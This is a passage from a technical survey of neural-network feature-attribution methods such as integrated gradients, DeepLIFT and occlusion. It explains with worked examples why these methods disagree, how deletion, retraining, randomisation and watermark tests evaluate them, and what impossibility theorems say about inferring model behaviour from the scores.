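When participants saw disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7 per cent. Many of their reasons had little to do with the explanations they were shown. For integrated gradients, 86 per cent of the reasons were that its paper was better. Other participants preferred LIME or KernelSHAP because people commonly use them for tabular data.

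The paper also reports that 86 per cent of responses about everyday work described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 14 people. One participant said the choice depends on whether one wants to compare with a baseline or describe the model's behaviour close to the input, which seems right.

### One formula, five sets of scores

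Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different effects. They generated data from the formula

Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise

X1 and X2 are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, respectively. X3 is uniform between −1 and 2, and X4 is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network was trained on 2,000 examples, and attributions were computed for 1,000 more.

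They sort the methods into four groups, and applying these to the formula itself shows how they differ. For the input (1, 2, 1, 1), where the formula gives 5 without the noise, the scores are:

| Group | Method | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient × input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
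| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, mean baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Shapley-based | Expected gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

X2 ranks first under integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and last with a baseline of the mean. Both rankings are correct, because its value of 2 adds 2 to the output compared with zero and nothing compared with the mean. DeepLIFT, also a reference-based method, gave such similar scores that Koenen and Wright plotted only those from integrated gradients. They did not test occlusion, but on this formula it would match integrated gradients for either baseline, because the features have no joint effects.

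Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison with their own network and also found low agreement between rankings. They then correlated two methods' scores for each feature across all defendants. The methods agreed well by this measure, except for those that use the plain gradient.

The two findings are compatible. In a model without joint effects, the score for feature i is

Ai = gi(xi) − gi(x′i)

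where gi is that feature's own contribution to the output. Changing the baseline changes only the second term, which is the same for every defendant. It therefore shifts all the scores for a feature by the same amount, and their correlation with the old scores is exactly 1. But the shift differs from feature to feature, so the order of the features for a single defendant can change completely.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement. This explains well how methods can agree about effects and still produce conflicting rankings. However, their simulations contain only independent features without joint effects, and joint effects are what make occlusion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT differ when the baseline is the same. They acknowledge this limit and leave interactions to future work. Correlation also doesn't detect errors of scale. For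 the formula, gradient × input gives X3 a score of 2·x3², which is twice its actual contribution but still correlates perfectly with it.

### Scaling, encoding and importance

Analysts usually preprocess data before feeding it into a network, and how they do so can affect the attributions. Koenen and Wright tested this with 12 features of equal strength, training networks on 200 simulated datasets for each setting. They compared each method's scores with the features' known contributions.

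Z-score scaling subtracts a continuous feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so zero becomes the average value. With this scaling, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT tracked the true contributions closely. When the researchers left the features unscaled, or divided each one by its largest absolute value, zero was no longer the average. Methods with a zero baseline then gave less accurate and less stable scores, especially when a feature's effect was nonlinear. Using the mean as the baseline corrected the problem.

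A poor fit is unlikely to be the cause. For effects with sudden jumps, the networks explained similar shares of the variance: 57 per cent without scaling, 60 per cent with z-scores and 57 per cent with the other scaling. However, a baseline of zero corresponded to a different unscaled input in each.

The same problem occurred when categories were coded as the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which also imposes an order that doesn't exist. Most methods agreed with the usual alternative, one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. Plain gradients estimated contributions poorly whatever the scaling, and for categorical features their estimates sometimes correlated negatively with the true contributions.

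In another test, however, plain gradients did very well. Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome. For each case, they counted how many of the ten features with the largest absolute scores affected the outcome. For linear effects and categories, the gradient identified the relevant features almost perfectly.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a mean baseline did noticeably worse. With that baseline, an important feature whose value is close to its mean contributes little, so it drops out of the top ten. Averaging over many baselines worked better than using the mean, and DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was among the most reliable methods. A method can therefore be good at measuring contributions but poor at identifying the features a model uses, or the reverse.

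### More recent comparisons

Averaging over many predictions also reduces the disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, another name for expected gradients, on a network that analyses multichannel recordings. The two methods' overall channel rankings had a correlation of 0.93. The methods also agreed well on how scores varied over time within the most important channels, but they agreed less well on a few other channels with high overall relevance.

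The study cites this to support showing DeepLIFT's scores to its users. The high correlation makes it unlikely that the choice of method affected which channels ranked highest overall. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know which moment in a recording led to a particular diagnosis.

Fewer studies seem to measure directly how far the methods agree on current language models, although researchers do run the methods on them. For example, *Noiser* (2025), which proposes a new attribution method for such models, compares integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, among other methods.

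Some engineers treat agreement between methods as a check on the result. Wei and colleagues, for instance, combine four methods, including occlusion and integrated gradients, to find faulty aircraft sensors. Comparing methods can expose a mistake in one calculation, but methods that share a baseline may agree because they share its faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead adds consensus between explanation methods to the network's training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement remains. This may reduce confusion for users, but it changes the network and doesn't show which scores were right for the original one.

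### Probability or logit

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices in how a method is defined: what counts as absence, the baseline, the path, how inputs are altered and the rule for passing scores back. Users make further choices when they run a method, and these can lead even the same method to give different results.

One such choice is whether to explain a classifier's probability or its logit, the number that the last step turns into the probability. In the earlier sigmoid example, x1's score for the probability halved only because x2 had also risen, so Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the logit.

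The choice can also create disagreement between methods. Take a network with the logit

y = 10·(1 − ReLU(1 − x1)) + 20·ReLU(x2 − 1)

and compare the input (2, 2) with the baseline (0, 0). The first term rises from 0 to 10 and the second from 0 to 20. Rounded to two decimals, the scores are:

| Output explained | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT, Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (10, 20) | (10, 20) | (10, 20) |
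| Probability | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.17, 0.33) |

All three methods agree on the logit because the features don't interact in it. The sigmoid makes them interact, since either term is enough to bring the probability close to 1. Removing one feature therefore barely changes the probability, so occlusion gives both features scores near zero. Along the straight line from the baseline, x1 has its whole effect before x2 has any, so integrated gradients assigns the whole attribution to x1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies both logit scores by the same number, which preserves their ratio. A study that explains probabilities can therefore find more disagreement than one that explains logits, even for the same network and inputs.

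Logits have a drawback when there are several classes. A feature that adds 5 to the logit of every class doesn't change any of the probabilities, but it scores 5 for whichever class the user explains. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting the feature's average score over all classes. The feature above then scores 0, and a feature that contributes 6, 3 and 0 to three classes scores 3, 0 and −3.

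### Signs, colour channels and word vectors

Some software ranks features by signed score and some by absolute value, and this choice can determine whether two methods agree on the order. On the small network, occlusion gave x1 and x2 scores of 1 and −1, while integrated gradients gave them 1.5 and −0.5. x1 ranks above x2 under both methods when the scores are signed, but the two features tie under occlusion when ranked by absolute value, while x1 still ranks first under integrated gradients.

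Absolute values suit a user who wants to find everything the network responds to, but a bank that has to tell an applicant what counted against them needs the signs. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 19 considered the sign critical. Taking absolute values also destroys completeness. The scores 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, the change in the output, but their absolute values add up to 2.

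A similar choice arises when one feature consists of several numbers. A pixel in a colour photograph has red, green and blue values, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT score each one separately. The pixel can look irrelevant or important depending on how the software combines these scores. For example, scores of 4, −3 and −1 give 0 if the software adds them, 4 if it takes the largest absolute value, and 8 if it adds the absolute values.

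The same question arises with words. The news classifier in Krishna and colleagues' study represents each word by 300 numbers, so the user has to reduce 300 scores to one. Adding them up preserves completeness, but large scores with opposite signs cancel. Measuring their overall size avoids the cancellation, but it loses the sign and gives high scores to words whose effects mostly cancel. Koenen and Wright used sums when a categorical feature occupied several columns.

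With occlusion, the user can remove a whole word or pixel at once and get a single score for it. That score can differ from the sum of the scores from 300 separate removals, just as a patch's score can differ from the sum of its pixels' scores.

### Steps and software

For integrated gradients, the user also chooses the number of steps. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which applies integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to the words in a transformer's input, uses a testing range of 20 to 1,000 steps. Even with the same number of steps, two programs can give different results if they compute the gradients at different points. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula uses the end of each interval, while Shrikumar and colleagues used the midpoint in their experiment with digits.

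On the small network, five steps with endpoints gave scores of 1.8 and −0.6. Five steps with midpoints give 1.2 and −0.4, if the software treats the slope at the kink of a ReLU as zero. The exact scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the endpoint version overstates the size of both contributions and the midpoint version understates it. The difference between the two versions shrinks as the number of steps increases.

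The name of a method doesn't settle the calculation either, since "DeepLIFT" may mean the Rescale rule in one program and RevealCancel in another.

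## Whether tests can show which attribution is right

When integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion give different scores, it is hard to test which is right because nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained network. If a map highlights the background of a photograph, the network may rely on the background, or the method may misrepresent the network. If the tester has altered the photograph, the alteration may also have caused the highlighting.

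Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not separate these causes. Tests that leave the photograph unaltered have problems too. Some measure how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object, but the surroundings can also be evidence. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the butterfly.

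Some attribution methods largely ignore the network they are supposed to explain, and tests can detect this. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That may be true of the three methods here, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule.

### Deleting the highest-scoring features

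The most common test ranks the features by attribution, replaces them with a baseline value in that order, and records the output after each step. The method whose ranking lowers the output fastest is judged the best.

If the test removes a single feature, occlusion wins by construction, because its scores are the very drops that the test measures. The advantage can disappear when more features go. To see this, add a third input to the two smoke detectors:

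f(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.3·x3

At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.3). Integrated gradients and both DeepLIFT rules give (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Deleting features in these orders has the following effect:

| Features deleted | Output, occlusion's order | Output, order of the other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
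| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion does best after one deletion but is outperformed after two, even though the network and the attribution scores stay the same. Ancona and colleagues found the same reversal in a test on a handwritten zero.

The choice of replacement value can also affect which method scores best. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the output little if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input were among the best methods, but when they added random noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Setting a feature to zero matches the baseline of the first three methods, while adding noise matches the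 small changes that a gradient describes. The study did not test DeepLIFT.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, raise a different objection. Suppose x1 is a useful signal plus background noise, and x2 records only the noise. A good network computes x1 − x2, which leaves the signal. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor, because it is not associated with the outcome but helps remove noise from a feature that is. Deleting x2 makes the predictions worse, so methods that give it a high score do better on removal tests, which Clark and colleagues count against the tests. Their objection is fair if the user is looking for features associated with a disease, for example, but a high score for x2 is right if the user wants to know what the network used.

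### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to deal with the problem of unnatural images. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every image in the dataset.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, with a constant value.
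3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, so their strangeness alone should not reduce its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data by deleting the uninformative features first. Accuracy held steady until they had deleted 75 per cent of the features and reached the informative ones.

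Integrated gradients does badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested integrated gradients and DeepSHAP on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When either method determined which pixels to remove, the retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients identified important pixels poorly, and remarks that satisfying axioms such as completeness had not helped. That study compared eight methods at five levels of deletion with three repeats, which required training 120 networks, so it could not use larger photographs.

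However, a correct attribution can fail ROAR. If the network uses only the first of the two thermometers that always agree, the correct scores are (1, 0). But when we delete x1 from the data and retrain, the new network learns to use x2 and predicts just as well, so the correct scores look worthless under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

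Neighbouring pixels are redundant in much the same way, which may explain part of the poor result for integrated gradients. Its high scores are often scattered, so deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves neighbours from which a new network can recover the content. With a smooth map, the test deletes whole regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* contains some evidence for this. Two methods with smooth maps slightly outperformed the method it proposes, but the difference disappeared after that method's maps were smoothed too.

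The opposite error can also occur, with accuracy staying high even though the method found the right pixels. If a method deletes exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3, the hole has the shape of a 3, and a new network can learn to recognise the hole.

Shih and colleagues conclude that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular network. This seems right, and it means that ROAR doesn't test what any of the three methods is defined to measure, since each explains one fixed network. When they ran ROAR on pairs of classes, occlusion with GANMEX baselines did best overall, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline was among the methods that did worse. The choice of baseline may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

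### Randomising the network

A more modest test checks only whether an attribution depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They randomized all the weights at once, one layer after another until the whole network was random, and single layers while the others kept their trained weights. In a second test, they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels, so it could not learn what the classes look like. If the map barely changes in these tests, it can't help anyone find faults in the network.

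According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these tests showed that guided backpropagation's maps hardly depended on the weights or the labels. This result is useful because the maps look convincing and the method does well on other measures.

For methods that multiply by the input, a test's result can depend on whether it compares signed scores or absolute values. For example, a linear network might take three pixels of brightness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with a black baseline. With weights of 1, −1 and 1, occlusion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give scores of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1. If the weights change to −1, 1 and 1, the scores become −0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Two scores change sign, but the absolute values stay the same. This example is extreme because all the weights have the same size, but real maps of absolute values also retain some of the photograph's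 brightness.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results also depend on the images. If a photograph has one prominent object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both trace it. The paper therefore used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to identify, and they differed from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

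Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that an attribution is right. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would easily pass the original test. Randomisation can be used to detect a method that ignores the network, but not to determine whether (1, −1) or (1.5, −0.5) is the better attribution for the small network.

### Making some attributions impossible

Another approach is to build a network in which some inputs cannot affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged photographs in 2 × 2 grids and explained the score for the class of one photograph. They measured the share of positive attribution that falls on that photograph, which is 1 if none falls elsewhere and 0.25 if it is spread evenly over the grid.

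In the standard version of the test, the network processes the whole grid, so any photograph can affect any class score. In a stricter version called DiFull, Rao and colleagues passed each photograph through the network separately and gave each its own classifier. The other three photographs then have no connection to the score, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong. The researchers put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that highlight everything typical of a class. They used the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18 and computed 2,000 attributions per method for each version.

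On DiFull, integrated gradients was close to perfect and occlusion did well. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions according to the activity of a late layer, credited both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could have affected the score. Rao and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but its multipliers pass only along connections, so it would also give the disconnected photographs zero. DiFull checks whether unused inputs receive zero attribution, which is true of integrated gradients and occlusion by definition. The test can therefore rule out Grad-CAM, but it can't rank integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion.

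Results did differ on the standard grid. When Rao and colleagues scored pixels, positive attributions from integrated gradients were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. When they scored the units of the last layer before the classifier instead, integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring the pixel scores also helped, and with a very wide blur (257 pixels on a 448 × 448 image), integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on VGG11.

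The measure itself may explain some of this improvement. It counts only positive scores, so a photograph whose pixels score +5 and −5 adds 5 to the misplaced attribution, though its total is zero. Blurring lets such scores cancel, which fits Kapishnikov and colleagues' account of the noise in these maps.

However, a low score on the standard grid does not always mean the method is at fault. One grid contained two breeds of dog, and occlusion credited both dogs when explaining the model's score for one breed. Because the breeds share many features, the second dog really did affect that score. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that neither version can check how a method distributes attribution within the right photograph.

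### Planting a watermark

Clark and colleagues controlled whether a watermark could help a network tell cats from dogs. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was no help in predicting the class. The third had no watermarks.

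The networks trained on the first set did use the shortcut. They gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat with probability 0.92 on similar test images, but this fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. If attributions show what a network has learned, they should give the watermark a much higher score for these networks than for those trained on the second set.

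Whether the network had learned from the first set or the second barely affected the scores. Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For both training sets, this ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. For integrated gradients, the presence of the watermark explained 64 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while the choice between the two training sets explained only 2 per cent. The watermark scored higher still for networks that had never seen one in training. The other four methods tested gave similar results, but they did not include DeepLIFT or occlusion.

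This is a serious problem for anyone who uses integrated gradients to look for shortcuts, because a bright watermark in the map does not show that the network associates the watermark with dogs. But for three reasons, the experiment does not fully support Clark and colleagues' broader conclusion that the attributions are largely independent of the network.

The first is the baseline, which their software sets to zero by default, meaning black here. A pale watermark moves pixels further from black, so their integrated-gradients scores should rise somewhat. Clark and colleagues also trained networks on images with inverted values, in which 0 stands for white. Adding the watermark then lowered its relative score for networks trained on the first two sets. They take this as evidence that raw pixel values drive the scores, since inverting the values leaves the picture unchanged. But the zero baseline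 then stands for a different image, as in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment with shifted digits.

Second, they took absolute values, so the watermark's total effect might be close to zero even if its pixels have large scores.

Third, the training set does not determine what a network does with a particular image. A network trained without watermarks may still respond to one, and a network from the second set may use the watermark's pixels to infer what is underneath. In both cases, some attribution to the watermark could be correct. Since every test image exists with and without the watermark, the watermark's effect could be measured by subtracting one output from the other. This difference is an occlusion score with the clean photograph as the baseline, and it would be a fairer standard for the watermark's total attribution than the network's training history.

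### What the scores cannot reveal

Mathematical results avoid the problem of altered images. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees the scores and wants to infer how the output would change if one feature moved a little. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering a certain feature would help. The theorem has four conditions:

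- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear in the sense that, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline lies outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include all those that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart and continue as straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can do this.

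Under these conditions, a rule that uses the score to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", can do no better in the worst case than a coin toss. The rule's lowest probability of being right over the models that rise and its lowest over the models that fall add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

Three models, each with a single feature, show why. The input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values between 1.5 and 2.5.

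| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope near 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x − 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. ReLU(x − 1) and 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) therefore both score 1, although raising x above 2 increases the first and decreases the second. ReLU(x − 1) and x − 1 are identical throughout the range of interest, but they score 1 and 2. The score depends on the output at the baseline, and a flexible model's output can vary in any way between the baseline and the range of interest.

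Bilodeau and colleagues name integrated gradients and SHAP as methods that meet the conditions. They do not discuss DeepLIFT or occlusion, but the table applies to both. DeepLIFT is complete on networks like these, so its scores are the same. Occlusion is not complete in general, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. But with a single feature, its score is also the output at 2 minus the output at 0, so it can't distinguish the rising model from the falling one either.

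The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

A worst-case result doesn't show how often the inference fails in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average result for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. This requires a condition they leave out, such as the baselines averaging zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, for example, the signs differ in only about 2 per cent of cases.

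Their experiments are more informative. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. They then checked whether the feature's attribution score predicted both the direction of the change in output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients was close to guessing in almost every case, whether the baseline was zero or each feature's minimum. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

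These questions favour the gradient's definition because they concern small changes around the input, like the effect of the next dollar in the two-investment example. The results therefore don't show that integrated gradients measures contributions badly, but they matter because people often use such scores to answer local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result.

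*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to the paper, an explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing tangible about the model unless one assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. Taken literally, this is too strong for complete methods, whose scores at least reveal the difference between two outputs, but users rarely want to know only that difference.

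Despite the impossibility theorem, the scores still correctly describe the change from the baseline. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by its nonzero difference from the baseline also gives that feature's slope. The gradient describes the effect of small enough changes to the input. Users can always run the model on the inputs in question.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes to find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ of its current value. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect changes of at least ε. With n runs at random points, the probability of detecting a feature that matters is

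1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect it with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. For ten features that may change together, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 runs. This procedure resembles occlusion with nearby values as replacements instead of a distant baseline, and it becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

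### Choosing the neighbourhood first

Han and colleagues published their paper six months before the impossibility theorems, so it is not a reply to them, but it does suggest how to choose a method in spite of them. They argue that eight attribution methods all do the same thing, which is to approximate the network by a linear model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, meaning the set of altered inputs over which the approximation should be good, and in how they measure its error. With a baseline of zero, the neighbourhoods include:

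| Method | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Inputs extremely close to the actual one |
| SmoothGrad | The input with random noise added |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by factors very close to 1 |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature removed at a time |

For integrated gradients, the linear model has one weight per feature, and the error is the average squared difference between that weight and xi · ∂f/∂xi along the line. The mean of a set of values minimizes the average squared difference from them, so the best weight is xi times the average gradient, which is the integrated-gradients score. For occlusion, the linear model only has to match the change caused by removing each feature alone, and the occlusion scores match it exactly.

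Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear model fits a network in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. They prove this by constructing a neighbourhood that contains the input where the model's error is largest. On the small network, the occlusion scores predict the effect of removing either feature alone but not both together, while the integrated-gradients scores predict the effect of removing both together but not either alone.

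A user should therefore first decide which changes to the input matter, then choose the method whose neighbourhood matches them. The test should match those changes too, as the life-expectancy experiment shows. For a user who cares about small fluctuations, a comparison that replaces features with zeros will probably favour the wrong method.

Their second recommendation, that a method should recover a linear network's weights, is less convincing. The gradient does this, but occlusion and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore prefer the gradient, SmoothGrad or a version of integrated gradients without the multiplication. This is good advice for someone who wants to know the slopes, but the investor who asks how much each investment contributed needs the multiplication to get the right answer.

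DeepLIFT does not fit this account because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, even though such networks have the same best linear approximation in any neighbourhood. Han and colleagues exclude it for this reason. When the Rescale rule equals integrated gradients, as on networks with a single hidden layer, the user can rely on the neighbourhood of integrated gradients. On deeper networks, there may be no neighbourhood to guide the choice, and the user would have to check DeepLIFT's scores by making the relevant changes to the input and running the network.
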